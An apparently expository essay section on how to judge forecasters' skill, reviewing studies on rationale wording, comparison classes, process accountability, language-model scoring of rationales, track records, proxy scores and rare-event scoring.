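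The program scores each rationale from 0 to 1, estimating the probability that it contains a comparison class. On more than 300 other rationales, these scores correlated at 0.52 with one researcher's blind ratings, so the program detects comparison classes only roughly.

### Two invented rationales

Suppose two forecasters are asked on 1 July whether a country's finance minister will leave office before the end of the year, and each writes 25 words.

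- Dan says 80%: "The minister will go soon. Voters hate her budget; moreover, the party will need a scapegoat, and she has few real friends in the cabinet."
- Eve says 10%: "Two of the last ten ministers did leave at this stage. However, the budget passed a month ago, so perhaps the risk has since fallen."

The percentages below count only the example words above, whereas the real program has much longer lists.

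| Feature | Dan | Eve |
|---|---|---|
| Future words | 12% ("will" twice, "soon") | 0% |
| Past words | 0% | 8% ("did", "ago") |
| Tentative words | 0% | 4% ("perhaps") |
| Kind of complexity | Elaborative ("moreover") | Dialectical ("however") |
| Comparison class | None | The last ten ministers |

Eve looks like the better forecaster on every row, but these measures of wording can't show whether two of the last ten ministers really left, or whether those ten are a sensible comparison. Eve would get the same scores on them if she had made the figure up. If Dan knows that the prime minister has already asked for a resignation letter, he is right to ignore the other ministers. If the minister stays, Eve's Brier score is 0.02 and Dan's is 1.28. If she leaves, Eve's is 1.62 and Dan's is 0.08.

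### Tentative people and tentative forecasts

*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) analysed 55,099 forecasts with rationales, made by 2,284 people on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website. It compared the 500 most accurate people with the 500 least accurate.

The accurate group wrote more, averaging 69 words compared with 47 (counting punctuation marks as words). They made more uncertain statements, used more numbers and quoted outside sources more often. They also wrote more about the past and less about the present and future. Their language was less emotional, and they used fewer pronouns overall but used "I" and "my" more often.

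The researchers then trained models to tell good forecasters from bad ones by their text alone. The best model was right 65% of the time when sorting everyone into roughly a better and a worse half. It was right 77% of the time when it only had to separate the top 200 from the bottom 200, but someone choosing an adviser rarely faces such an easy comparison.

In a more practical test, the models were given only each person's first rationale. Of the 100 people each model ranked highest, between 64 and 67 were in the more accurate half, compared with 62 when people were ranked by the score of their first forecast. One rationale was therefore about as informative as one scored forecast. A single score is weak evidence of accuracy, but a rationale can be assessed before the outcome is known.

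The phrases that the simplest model relied on suggest another reason for caution. "It seems unlikely", "there is no" and "they won't" raised a forecaster's rating, while "there will be" and "he will" lowered it. If most of the events being forecast on the site didn't happen, as in GJP's tournament, the model may partly have learned to give higher ratings to people who expect nothing to happen. This can't be the full explanation, because "will continue to" and "will still be" also lowered the rating, and both usually predict no change. But a model that had learned this pattern would give a lower rating to anyone who forecast a rare event, including the few who were right.

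Zong and colleagues found the opposite result for uncertain wording in forecasts of company earnings. They collected 16,044 notes by 19 analysts at a financial research firm and compared the error in each forecast with the same analyst's average. The accurate notes again focused more on the past and less on the present and future, but they contained fewer uncertain statements than the inaccurate ones.

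The two results can both be true. On the website, the researchers compared different people, and the better forecasters hedged more. In the earnings data, they compared each analyst's notes with her other notes, and she may hedge when she has good reason to be unsure. If a company's profits were erratic, she would write "perhaps" and also make a larger error. On this reading, readers have reason to prefer advisers who hedge more, but to rely least on the claims an adviser hedges most.

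Zong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 between how much analysts hedged and how accurate they were on average. With only 19 analysts, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.63, and they did not adjust for how hard each analyst's companies were to predict. Their explanation is sensible, but this is a very weak test of it.

### Comparison classes and "however"

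Karvetski and colleagues looked for the same signs in two forecasting tournaments. The first study covers 485 paid workers from Mechanical Turk who forecast in 2019 and wrote 27,507 usable rationales. It measures accuracy by how much better or worse each forecast was than a consensus forecast made on the same day. The second study uses 69,263 rationales from GJP and covers 1,948 "forecaster-years", so someone who took part in three seasons counts three times. Both studies use only each person's first rationale on each question.

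| Feature of the rationales | Correlation with accuracy, paid workers | Correlation with accuracy, GJP |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Dialectical complexity | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Word count | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Tentative words | 0.17 | 0.03 |

These figures come from the draft. The published abstract includes the same claims about comparison classes and dialectical complexity, but omits the draft's claim that top forecasters write more about the past. In the draft's results, paid workers who focused more on the past tended to be more accurate (0.13), and those who focused more on the future tended to be less accurate (−0.09). GJP's forecasters showed the same pattern. These links are weak, which may be why the abstract omits the claim.

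A correlation of 0.20 gives a correct-pick rate of 56%, and 0.32 gives 60%. The lower figure is more impressive than it looks, because the open-mindedness questionnaire had failed among paid workers in what seems to be the same 2019 competition, yet the way they explained their forecasts gave some indication of their skill.

In GJP's last season, forecasters could tick a box to say that they had considered a comparison class, so what they said they did can be compared with what they wrote. How often they ticked it correlated with accuracy at 0.15, whereas the program's scores for their rationales correlated with accuracy at 0.33. The two measures correlated with each other at only 0.29, so many forecasters either ticked the box without writing down a comparison class or used one without ticking the box.

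Tentative wording is a much less dependable sign of accuracy. Among the paid workers, it predicted accuracy about as well as mentioning comparison classes did, but in GJP it hardly predicted accuracy at all. GJP's probability training made people more accurate and their writing less tentative. Perhaps people who have learned to express doubt as a number have less need to express it in words. If so, tentative wording means something different in a tournament than in an interview where nobody asks for a probability.

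### Longer rationales and better company

Length could produce some of these results by itself. A longer text has more room for a "however" or a comparison class, and people who write more may also do more research. Among the paid workers, word count correlated at more than 0.70 with the comparison-class score and with all the complexity scores. Taking 0.70 as the figure, the correlation between dialectical complexity and accuracy with length held constant is

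(0.20 − 0.12 × 0.70) / √((1 − 0.12²)(1 − 0.70²)) ≈ 0.16

The same calculation reduces the link for comparison classes from 0.18 to 0.14 and for elaborative complexity from 0.11 to 0.04. Most of the link therefore remains for "however" and almost none for "moreover", as the theory predicted.

GJP's higher correlations have another weakness, because the sample combines groups that worked under different conditions. Superforecasters wrote 61 to 83 words on average, depending on the season, and scored about 0.4 standard deviations above the mean. Untrained people working alone wrote 24 to 36 words and scored below it. Superforecasters also wrote for teammates who would question their rationales. Even if wording were unrelated to skill within either group, combining the two would make long, many-sided rationales look like a sign of skill. The figures from the paid workers, who did not work in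 teams, are probably a better guide to what wording shows about an individual.

Karvetski and colleagues also tested how well the text alone could identify a writer's group. They report the result as an AUC, the chance that a model given one rationale from each of two groups correctly tells which is which. Guessing would give 0.50. The model reached 0.60 for trained against untrained individuals, 0.65 for trained teams against trained individuals, and 0.64 for superforecasters against ordinary trained teams. They tested it on the same rationales they had used to fit it, which would, if anything, inflate these figures. Even so, a reader who relied on the model to tell a superforecaster's rationale from an ordinary team member's would pick the wrong one more than a third of the time.

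### Rewarding people for good explanations

In its last season, GJP told some forecasters that it would judge them on their reasoning instead of their accuracy. Psychologists call this "process accountability." The standard was a checklist from the training course. Forecasters were expected to give comparison classes and base rates, share the evidence they had found, explain their updates and consider rare events that could make the forecast wrong.

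Forecasters wrote much more when they were judged on how they reasoned, which is called process accountability. Karvetski and colleagues estimate that it added about 21 words to a rationale, compared with the roughly 32 words an untrained person working alone wrote, but improved accuracy by only 0.04 standard deviations. Working in a team added 9 words and improved accuracy by 0.18 standard deviations.

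The simple averages for that season don't show even the small gain.

| Trained forecasters | Average words | Standardized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no process accountability | 46 | 0.01 |
| Alone, judged on process | 62 | 0.00 |
| Alone, judged on process and accuracy | 58 | 0.09 |
| In teams, no process accountability | 54 | 0.21 |
| In teams, judged on process | 73 | 0.18 |
| In teams, judged on process and accuracy | 68 | 0.22 |

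After adjusting for the length of the rationales, process accountability raised the comparison-class score about as much as training or teamwork did. It led people to write down more of the recommended reasoning but didn't make them noticeably more accurate. The analysis includes only people who wrote at least ten rationales in the year, so it could miss an effect on those who wrote fewer. Still, this is the best available evidence on what happens to a text marker once people know it counts, and it suggests that the marker loses much of its value.

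The forecasters in this experiment still had to give probabilities that GJP would score, a check that doesn't apply to someone writing to win an argument. Karvetski and colleagues suggest testing their measures on media commentary and ideological debates, where persuasion often matters more than accuracy.

### Asking a language model to judge the reasoning

Word counts don't show whether an argument is one-sided or whether it supports the probability given with it. In their 2026 analysis of GJP's forecasts, Karvetski and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o give a score of 0, 1 or 2 to each of 60 patterns of reasoning, such as confirmation bias, oversimplification and attention to the deadline. They combined the scores using a type of regression that drops any pattern that adds too little to the prediction, then compared the result with a similar combination of older measures, including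 word counts, the complexity scores and the comparison-class program.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy, single forecasts | Correlation with accuracy, forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Older text measures, GJP | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Language model, GJP | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Language model, questions from 2025 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Human readers, GJP | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Human readers, questions from 2025 | 0.19 | 0.33 |

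The single-forecast column applies to a reader who has only one explanation from each forecaster. A correlation of 0.19 means picking the more accurate of two forecasts 56% of the time. The correlation of 0.51 for forecasters means picking the more accurate of two forecasters 67% of the time, but it requires at least ten rationales from each.

There were two reasons to distrust the GJP results. GPT-4o was trained on text written after the tournament, which could have included the outcomes of the questions. Also, one of the patterns that counted most in a forecaster's favour was agreeing with a teammate, which may only have identified people in teams, who forecast better. The 2025 data largely address both concerns, because those questions resolved after the model's training data ended and the participants forecast before any contact with a team. The researchers reused the GJP formula without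 refitting it, and the correlations were only slightly lower.

Agreement between the explanation and the forecast had the most weight of any pattern. A rationale that describes an event as very unlikely should come with a low probability, and forecasters whose words and numbers matched were more accurate. Readers can check this without technical knowledge, but only if the forecast includes a number. Of the patterns that counted against accuracy, extreme confidence and confirmation bias had the most weight for single forecasts, and oversimplification had the most weight for forecasters.

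The two signs of open-mindedness added surprisingly little. Actively open-minded thinking, one of the 60 patterns, had a weight of only 0.003, compared with 0.046 for agreement between words and number. The pattern for weighing conflicting considerations dropped out altogether. In the formula for the older measures, the comparison-class score had a weight of 0.048 and dialectical complexity had 0.004. These weights measure what each item adds to the others, so they don't contradict the earlier correlation of 0.28 for dialectical complexity. But a reader who has already checked for a comparison class seems to learn little more by looking for words like "however".

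In the 2026 paper, the comparison-class score alone correlated with accuracy at 0.28, close to the 0.32 found earlier. Both figures come from GJP data, so the newer one is more a recalculation than a replication.

The wording of explanations was much more useful for identifying weak forecasters than excellent ones. When Karvetski and colleagues sorted single forecasts by the language model's score, accuracy rose steeply within the bottom third and then hardly changed. A terrible explanation is a reason to discount a forecast, but the difference between a good explanation and a very good one is almost no help in telling which forecast is more accurate.

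The scoring method is also more sensitive to the prompt than the results suggest. GPT-4o rated all 60 patterns at once. When the researchers instead asked it about one pattern at a time, it found clear evidence of a mismatch between forecast and explanation in 497 out of 500 rationales, which it had not done when given the full list. Someone who asks a chatbot whether an article's author shows confirmation bias may get an answer that depends mostly on how she asked.

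### What human readers reward

During GJP's last season, forecasters rated the usefulness of other people's rationales on a five-point scale. Their ratings correlated at 0.07 with the accuracy of single forecasts, while the language model's scores for the same rationales correlated at 0.23. The comparison is unfair to the forecasters, because the model was given the probability that went with each rationale and they weren't. The model's scores depended most on whether the rationale matched the probability.

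The readers' main mistake was to give length far too much weight. The square root of the word count correlated at 0.62 with their ratings and at −0.03 with accuracy. They were generally right about which features were good or bad, but they almost ignored extreme confidence. They also disagreed with each other; the correlation between two readers' ratings averaged 0.33. These were experienced forecasters using a detailed checklist, so a member of the public would probably not do better.

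Readers did better with the 2025 questions, where their ratings of how helpful a rationale was correlated at 0.19 with accuracy, slightly ahead of the language model. They still favoured long rationales. Across all of GJP, the length of a rationale had almost no relationship with the accuracy of the single forecast, but it correlated at 0.24 with the accuracy of the forecaster, so long explanations seem to be a weak sign of a diligent person.

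Researchers can also measure whether a rationale helps the people who read it. *Assessing Objective Recommendation Quality through Political Forecasting* (Schwartz, Rouhizadeh and colleagues, 2017) studied rationales that GJP had shown to other forecasters as tips. Those with words like "though", "since" and "whereas" tended to lead to more accurate updates. Dialectical writing can therefore help readers whatever the writer's skill, because readers who see both sides can weigh them for themselves.

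### Arguments and heated discussions

All these methods treat a rationale as a collection of features and mostly don't capture how its argument fits together. In *FORECAST2023*, Górska, Lawrence and Reed (2024) mapped the arguments in 205 rationales from the 2019 tournament. Trained analysts divided each text into claims and marked which claims supported, restated or opposed others.

Of the 1,583 links they found within rationales or between rationales and forecasts, 61% were supporting links, 34% were restatements and 5% were conflicts. That is nearly five supporting links per rationale but only about one conflict for every three rationales. One conflict came from a forecaster who gave the French president, Emmanuel Macron, a 5% chance of a serious disruption to his leadership. The forecaster admitted that Macron had made damaging mistakes but argued that he was regaining enough popularity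 to stay in office.

Most of the forecasters in Górska and colleagues' counts barely argued against themselves, so there was little to distinguish one from another. This helps explain why dialectical complexity is only a modest marker of accuracy, though Górska and colleagues have not tested whether better forecasters argue differently.

*When Crowds Fail* applies text analysis to whole discussions on a community forecasting site. A model with 14 variables explained 28.6% of the variation in the crowds' accuracy on data set aside for testing. Crowds made larger errors when their discussions had more comments per prediction, more swearing or more exclamation marks. Their errors were slightly smaller when the discussions contained more anxious language.

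A crowd may argue more about a question because it is hard, so calming the discussion might not improve the forecast. The finding about informal language also conflicts with GJP's results, in which the most accurate groups, teams and superforecasters, used more informal words in their rationales. The word lists for informality include "agree" and "haha" as well as swearing, so friendly teammates and angry strangers can get similar scores. This makes informality an unreliable sign of accuracy across settings.

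### Rationales written by language models

People who write comparison classes unprompted may habitually think in them. A language model will write one whenever it is told to, so researchers can test whether recommended reasoning improves its forecasts. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) reports such a test on several models. A prompt that combined reasoning about frequencies with step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy, as did several prompts that combined many techniques. But a prompt to reason with conditional odds, written by a superforecaster, made the models' forecasts worse.

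These comparisons were not adjusted for the number of prompts tested, and with enough prompts a few will appear to help or harm by chance. The result for the superforecaster's prompt is still a useful warning that a procedure that suits a skilled person may not help a model that merely follows the instructions, even though the model's text could look just as careful.

*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) distinguishes what models write from what they do. It covers 1,456 rationales that seven models gave for football forecasts a day before the match. Another language model labelled each rationale only for whether it mentioned topics such as betting odds, recent form or injuries. A model can mention a striker's injury without having checked it or used it in the forecast.

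The researchers also recorded whether the models searched for information when they could. The models did so for 84.5% of these forecasts, though individual models' rates ranged from 48.4% to 100%. A search log shows that a model looked something up, but a model can write a sentence about recent form without searching. Human forecasters rarely leave such a log, and they can now ask a model to turn a hunch into a paragraph that includes a base rate and the word "however".

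## Past accuracy compared with signs of thinking style

A good average Brier score over a hundred questions is harder to fake than an explanation that includes a base rate and the word "however." Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence about experts. GJP's data support him, but a track record has to be fairly long before it predicts accuracy better than the best of the other markers, and few public commentators have one that long.

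### The same test for every marker

Studies of forecasters differ in their participants, questions and measures of accuracy, so we can't safely rank a correlation of 0.30 from one study above 0.20 from another. Atanasov and Himmelstein avoided this problem by testing many markers on one sample, the 515 GJP forecasters from the research on small steps. They again measured markers and accuracy on different halves of each person's questions. Questionnaires and intelligence tests didn't need this split, and between 311 and 409 of the forecasters had completed them.

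| Marker | Correlation with accuracy | Correct-pick rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past accuracy | 0.74 | 77% |
| Closeness to the crowd's forecast | 0.60 | 70% |
| Closeness to the crowd, first forecasts only | 0.52 | 67% |
| Small steps | 0.45 | 65% |
| Frequent updates | 0.32 | 60% |
| Intelligence tests | 0.27 | 59% |
| Confident first forecasts | 0.15 | 55% |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 | 53% |
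| Fox-like style | 0.08 | 53% |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 | 50% |

In predicting who forecasts well, past accuracy improves on a coin toss by 27 percentage points, and the open-mindedness questionnaire improves on it by 3. Forecasters' descriptions of themselves were generally of little use. People who described themselves as conscientious were slightly less accurate than others (−0.13), and having an advanced degree made no difference.

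### What each marker adds to the others

Several of these markers overlap. Atanasov and Himmelstein left AOT out of four regressions, which show how much each of the other markers adds. These regressions come in two pairs, and the second in each pair swaps the halves.

The first two regressions simulate a tournament in which nobody knows any outcomes yet. Closeness of first forecasts to the crowd had the largest weight (0.137 in one run and 0.098 in the other), followed by confident first forecasts (0.060 and 0.042) and frequent updates (0.031 and 0.033). The weight on small steps was unstable (0.004 and 0.040). Step size and closeness to the crowd correlate at about 0.6, so either can substitute for the other in the regression. This fits the earlier evidence that people who take small steps do well mainly because their first forecasts are good.

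Tetlock's experts were overconfident, but confidence probably helped here because an average of many people's forecasts tends to be too cautious. If the crowd's forecast is 20%, someone at 10% will usually do better than someone at 30%, though both are equally far from the crowd. Atanasov and Himmelstein had already pushed the crowd's forecast away from 50% to correct for this, and they think confidence might have added little or nothing if they had pushed it further.

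The second pair of regressions adds accuracy on the resolved half of the questions and includes people's behaviour on the other half, which researchers can observe before those questions resolve. Past accuracy kept substantial weight, and so did closeness to the crowd on the new questions (0.109 and 0.116). Updating in small steps on the new questions added a little (0.017 and 0.014), as did a history of frequent updating in one of the two runs. Someone who knows a forecaster's record can therefore still learn slightly more from how she updates.

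### Forecasters without a record

Past accuracy can't be used to judge a forecaster who has just started. Himmelstein and colleagues call this the cold-start problem. They used the two seasons of the Hybrid Forecasting Competition to see how quickly a forecaster's record becomes more useful than tests taken before they start forecasting.

Personal traits explained 14% of the differences in accuracy among the first season's volunteer forecasters. Education accounted for almost half of that, more than either intelligence or thinking style. Among the second season's paid workers, few of whom had degrees, traits explained 11% of the differences and education contributed nothing.

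The researchers then added information about past performance as questions resolved. This information became more useful than traits once 20 questions had resolved. In the first season, after 80 questions had resolved, the best model explained 57% of the differences between forecasters, compared with 34% for simple standardized scores. That model comes from educational testing and treats questions like exam items. It accounts for some questions being harder than others, some separating good forecasters from bad ones more sharply, and all of them getting easier as the deadline approaches.

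A forecaster's record is less useful in practice than these results suggest. Until 40 questions had resolved, the most useful part of a volunteer's record was the number of forecasts she had made, not her accuracy. That number includes repeated forecasts on the same question, so it partly measures updating. For the paid workers, who had to make at least five forecasts per session, accuracy was the most useful part from the start. But even after 80 questions, the best model explained only 35% of the differences among them.

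The 57% also describes how well the model fitted the forecasts the researchers used to set its weights. When they tested their models on later questions, the correlations with accuracy were weaker.

| Information about the forecaster | Volunteers | Paid workers |
|---|---|---|
| Traits only | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Past performance only | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.39 | 0.54 |

Picks based on past performance were correct 63% of the time among the volunteers, using 60 questions, and 69% of the time among the paid workers, using 150 questions. Picks based on traits alone were correct 57% of the time in both groups, and adding traits to past performance did not improve the picks.

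Traits were more useful for improving a crowd's average forecast. Giving more weight to volunteers with promising traits reduced the crowd's Brier score from 0.271 to 0.239, and also weighting by past performance reduced it only slightly further, to 0.236. A rough measure of skill is enough for this purpose because errors in judging individuals partly cancel out across a crowd, which doesn't happen when someone is choosing between two advisers.

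### Does accuracy last?

The correlation of 0.74 comes from comparing random halves of each person's questions, which cover the same months and much of the same news. Predicting next year's accuracy from this year's is harder. Forecasters' positions on GJP's leaderboard correlated at 0.37 between the second and third seasons and at 0.44 between the third and fourth. Those correlations imply a correct-pick rate of 62% to 65%, which is no better than the rate for small steps in the main table. But the rate for small steps also comes from random halves, so it might fall similarly from one year to the next.

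GJP also ran prediction markets, which ranked people by their earnings from betting on outcomes. Those ranks were less stable, with correlations of 0.25 and 0.18. But *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) found markets and ordinary probability forecasts equally effective at identifying elite forecasters. These results need not conflict, because a method can identify the few best forecasters even if its ranking of everyone is less stable.

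Some of the instability comes from crude scoring. *An IRT forecasting model* used data from GJP's first three years to estimate forecasters' skill with an exam-style model that adjusts for the difficulty of each question. These estimates predicted fourth-year Brier scores better than the forecasters' average Brier scores from the first three years did.

### Scoring a forecast before the outcome

Closeness to the crowd was the best marker that doesn't require any outcomes. Researchers measure it with a proxy score, which puts the crowd's forecast where the Brier score has the outcome. If a forecaster says p and the crowd says c, her proxy score is

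2(p − c)²

and lower is better. With the crowd at 20%, a forecast of 30% scores 0.02 and one of 80% scores 0.72.

The method works perfectly if the crowd's forecast is the correct probability. The forecaster's expected Brier score is then

2(p − c)² + 2c(1 − c)

The second part is the same for everyone who answers the question, so ranking people by proxy score or by expected Brier score gives the same order. Real crowds aren't perfect, but they are usually more accurate than most of their members. Atanasov and Himmelstein summarise a 2017 study in which Witkowski and colleagues compared pairs of forecasters after 30 questions. The forecaster with the better proxy score was more accurate on other questions about 65% of the time.

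Even fewer questions may be enough. In *The Wisdom of Many in Few* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2023), 175 people forecast 11 events in politics, economics and public health five times, at three-week intervals. The researchers split the events into a group of five and a group of six in all 462 possible ways. Proxy scores on one group correlated at 0.44 on average with accuracy on the other, though they were slightly better at identifying poor forecasters than good ones.

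Proxy scores fail when one person is right and everyone else is wrong. Suppose the crowd says 20% but the evidence, properly understood, supports 70%. A lone dissenter who says 70% gets the worst proxy score in the group, 0.50, while someone who repeats the crowd's 20% gets a perfect 0. Yet the dissenter has the better expected Brier score, 0.42 compared with 0.92. Someone who said 70% for no good reason would get the same proxy score as the dissenter. Atanasov and Himmelstein acknowledge that such measures may be of limited use for finding accurate forecasters with unusual views.

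A forecaster who knows that people will judge her by proxy scores can also do well by copying the crowd. GJP ranked its participants by their real Brier scores, so they did not have this incentive to copy.

Contribution scores do reward useful dissent, because they measure how much worse the crowd's average forecast would have been without a particular person. If 19 forecasters make the same forecast and a twentieth, equally skilled, knows something they don't, removing one of the 19 hardly changes the average, but removing the twentieth may make it less accurate. These scores can't be calculated until the outcome is known, so they can't help with a question that will stay open for decades.

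Atanasov and Himmelstein imagine a tournament on existential risk, with questions lasting from several months to a hundred years. They expect accuracy to be of little use at first, updating habits to be very useful, and closeness to the crowd to be the most useful measure. They haven't tested this judgment. The closeness measure also depends on which crowd the organisers choose. If AI researchers and professional forecasters disagreed about a risk, measuring closeness to one group's average would favour that group's members.

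### A one-hour test

Another way to judge people without a record is to give them a better test. In *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, Himmelstein, Karger and colleagues describe a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variance in people's accuracy on a wide variety of events, equivalent to a correlation of 0.87 and a correct-pick rate of 83%. The test predicts accuracy better than one half of a GJP forecaster's record predicted the other half, which would be surprising unless the researchers measured accuracy with less noise than GJP did or corrected for the noise.

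The test includes real forecasting questions as well as cognitive tasks, so it measures more than thinking style. In the question format that Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues describe in *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, a person gives five estimates of one future quantity, from low to high. Together, the estimates show how likely she thinks different results are. This reveals more about her beliefs than a single yes/no probability, but nobody can score her answer until the quantity is known.

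Among the cognitive tasks, sensitivity to base rates and Bayesian reasoning predicted accuracy even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence. These abilities resemble two habits of good forecasters, using comparison classes and revising beliefs by the right amount. Unlike the AOT questionnaire, the tasks test whether people can do these things. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) are trying to make such testing even quicker.

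Two-thirds of superforecasters scored in the top quarter on the Forecasting Proficiency Test. If 1,000 people take it and 20 of them are superforecasters, about 13 of the 20 will be in the top 250, making up only about 5% of that group. But the top fifth of test-takers forecast about as accurately as superforecasters, so this low share matters less than it seems to. Many of these test-takers may have the skill without having entered a tournament.

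Atanasov and Himmelstein report promising results for two other measures. An 18-item test of whether people's probabilities are consistent with each other correlated at 0.50 with accuracy, though on only 11 questions. Skipping "impossible" questions, which have no correct answer, correlated at 0.46 with accuracy.

All these tests need the forecaster's cooperation. An employer can ask an applicant to spend an hour on them, but someone reading two articles about AI can't ask the writers to do the same.

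### What five or ten resolved questions are worth

GJP asked more than 100 questions in a season of about nine months. A public commentator rarely has nearly that many forecasts with a probability, a deadline and a known outcome. Suppose a commentator has made 60 predictions over several years. If a third had a deadline and a quarter of those also had a probability, only five could be scored.

The GJP data give a rough idea of what five are worth. The forecasters answered 113 questions on average, so each random half contained about 56, and the halves correlated at 0.74. Assume that every question reveals the same amount about skill and that luck on one question is independent of luck on another. The correlation between accuracy on n questions and accuracy on 56 others is then about

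1 / √((1 + 20/n)(1 + 20/56))

The 20 is the number of questions at which luck and skill contribute equally to the differences between people's average scores.

| Resolved questions | Correct-pick rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56% |
| 5 | 63% |
| 10 | 67% |
| 20 | 71% |
| 56 | 77% |
| 100 | 79% |

Accuracy on five resolved questions is less informative than a well-measured step size, and accuracy on ten is about as informative. The calculation is sensitive to how many questions were in each half. In another passage, Atanasov and Himmelstein put the number at 21.5, which would raise the rates for five and ten questions to 68% and 72%. The paid workers' results support the lower rates. Their two halves contained about 27 questions each and correlated at only 0.54, which implies slightly more luck per question than the formula assumes.

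Even the lower rates overstate how informative a commentator's record is, because GJP compared people's scores on the same questions. Two commentators may have no questions in common, so the one with the better Brier score may only have answered easier questions.

Short records are especially misleading about unlikely events, which is a problem when the disagreement is between estimates of 1% and 20%. Suppose ten unrelated events each have a 10% chance of happening. One forecaster correctly says 10% every time, and another says 2%. There is a 35% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the forecaster who said 2% gets the better score despite underestimating every risk. With five events, the chance that none happens is 59%, and it falls below 5% only with 29 or more.

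### Memorable successes and vague claims

Even when a commentator's record is short, readers usually see only the predictions that the commentator or an admirer has chosen to repeat. If 1,000 commentators each guessed the answers to five evenly balanced yes/no questions, about 31 would get all five right by luck. Those 31 would have a striking record to mention in their biographies, and nobody would have much reason to look up the others' records.

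Conversely, people may remember someone's spectacular error for years after forgetting her many sound forecasts. In either case, the remedy is to collect everything a person predicted in some period before checking what happened. This takes far more work than reading a list of successes, and it is impossible if most of the predictions were in conversations or deleted posts.

Vague wording makes the problem worse, because the reader has to supply the number. Suppose a writer says that a bank "could well" fail this year. If it fails, a sympathetic reader may remember this as an 80% forecast, which would score 0.08. If it survives, the same reader may remember it as 30%, which would score 0.18. If the writer had committed to a number in advance, she would have risked a score of 1.28 with 80% if the bank survived, or 0.98 with 30% if it failed. Her vague claim can look accurate either way, so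 it shouldn't count as part of a track record.

### Other subjects and longer horizons

Even a good record may come from questions that were easier than the one at hand or very different from it. Tetlock's study of experts offers some evidence on whether skill carries over to different questions. Atanasov and Himmelstein list the correlations from his book.

| Comparison | Calibration | Discrimination |
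|---|---|---|
| Short-term and long-term forecasts | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Inside and outside the expert's specialty | 0.39 | 0.31 |

Experts who did well on short-term questions therefore tended to do well on long-term ones. Choosing whichever of two experts had better short-term discrimination would identify the better long-term forecaster about 65% of the time. Skill carried over less well between subjects, and choosing by discrimination in one subject would identify the better forecaster in another 60% of the time. The discrimination figures are more informative than the calibration figures because someone like Ann can be well calibrated on any subject.

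Luck weakens correlations between two sets of forecasts even when they cover the same subject and period, so the gap between these correlations and GJP's 0.74 doesn't establish that much of an expert's skill is specific to a subject or time horizon. To separate the effect of luck from that of specialized skill, we would need to know how consistent Tetlock's experts were within each category. The correlations do show that some skill transfers, but Tetlock's long-term questions looked only about five years ahead, and applying that result to forecasts about AI in 2070 requires a much larger extrapolation.

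Most of the evidence on forecasting skill comes from geopolitics and economics. Clements (2020), in *Are Some Forecasters' Probability Assessments of Macro Variables Better*, found evidence that some professional economic forecasters assess probabilities better than others. Some earlier studies of single-number forecasts had not found such differences. In medicine, doctors who worked on a clinical trial were slightly less accurate than independent observers at predicting its results (−0.09), though chance could explain the difference. In the same study, a standard measure of researchers' publications and citations had no correlation with accuracy, but it correlated with accuracy at 0.15 in another study, which asked cancer researchers whether experiments would replicate. Professional standing is a poor substitute for a record of past accuracy in these fields as well.

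Machine learning may be an exception. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of research on generalists and specialists, suggests with only 40% confidence that expertise could bring significant gains in more complex fields such as machine learning. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* offers some support, reporting that superforecasters underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks by more than domain experts did.

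## Whether conviction does better on rare, transformative changes

A forecaster can get a very good average score by expecting little to change. In GJP's tournament, the status quo usually held, and people who stayed close to the crowd did well. But crowds tend to miss upheavals. Naked Capitalism (2014) reports that economists forecasting late in the previous year predicted none of the 62 recessions of 2008 and 2009. Gardner and Tetlock (2011) point out in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* that *The Economist*'s guide to 2011 gave no hint of the Arab uprisings, the Japanese tsunami or the killing of Osama bin Laden. They knew of no forecaster who had foreseen any of the three.

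Hedgehogs can therefore argue that average accuracy is the wrong test. Someone who is wrong about a hundred routine matters but right about one economic depression may be a more valuable adviser than someone with the opposite record. People who expect AI to transform the world are also forecasting a rare, major change, and they could fairly object to being tested mostly on questions where little changes.

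The economist John Cochrane made a different case for hedgehogs in his reply to Gardner and Tetlock. He accepts that simple correlations are good enough for predicting next quarter's unemployment. But economists mostly want to know what would happen if a government adopted some policy, and he thinks a few firm principles answer that better than a mixture of perspectives. His example is Milton Friedman, who argued in 1968 that continued inflation would not keep unemployment down. The high inflation and high unemployment of the 1970s proved him right. Many claims about AI catastrophe also concern what would happen if someone built a certain kind of system, and a tournament can score such a claim only if someone builds it.

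Bobby W. (2019), in *The Limits of Prediction*, similarly concedes that CIA analysts extrapolate well from the present but do little better than "throwing darts" when predicting breaks from the norm. In 1983 a CIA review panel studied judgments that preceded major surprises and found a "prejudice toward continuity". The worst judgments had predicted a single outcome based on conventional wisdom. Such predictions also show conviction, and a fox who gave several outcomes some chance would have avoided this mistake.

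### Making misses count for more

Tetlock tested the hedgehogs' defence in *Expert Political Judgment* by changing how much hits and false alarms counted. Counting false alarms less helps hedgehogs, because they predicted too much change. But the tests didn't change his overall verdict, and in 2011 he and Gardner still favoured the foxes. The Jason Collins blog notes that some experts who started out confident sounded like radical sceptics about forecasting by the time they had finished defending their records. Experts who doubt forecasting that much can excuse a bad record, but they can't consistently ask people to trust their next prediction of an upheaval.

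Weighting errors by their importance has a side effect. Suppose a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm. Someone who believes p and states q then has an expected penalty proportional to

10p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which is lowest when q = 10p/(1 + 9p). A forecaster who thinks an event has a 2% chance does best by saying 17%, and one who thinks 20% does best by saying 71%. The score now rewards exaggeration, and a reader can no longer tell what the forecaster believes.

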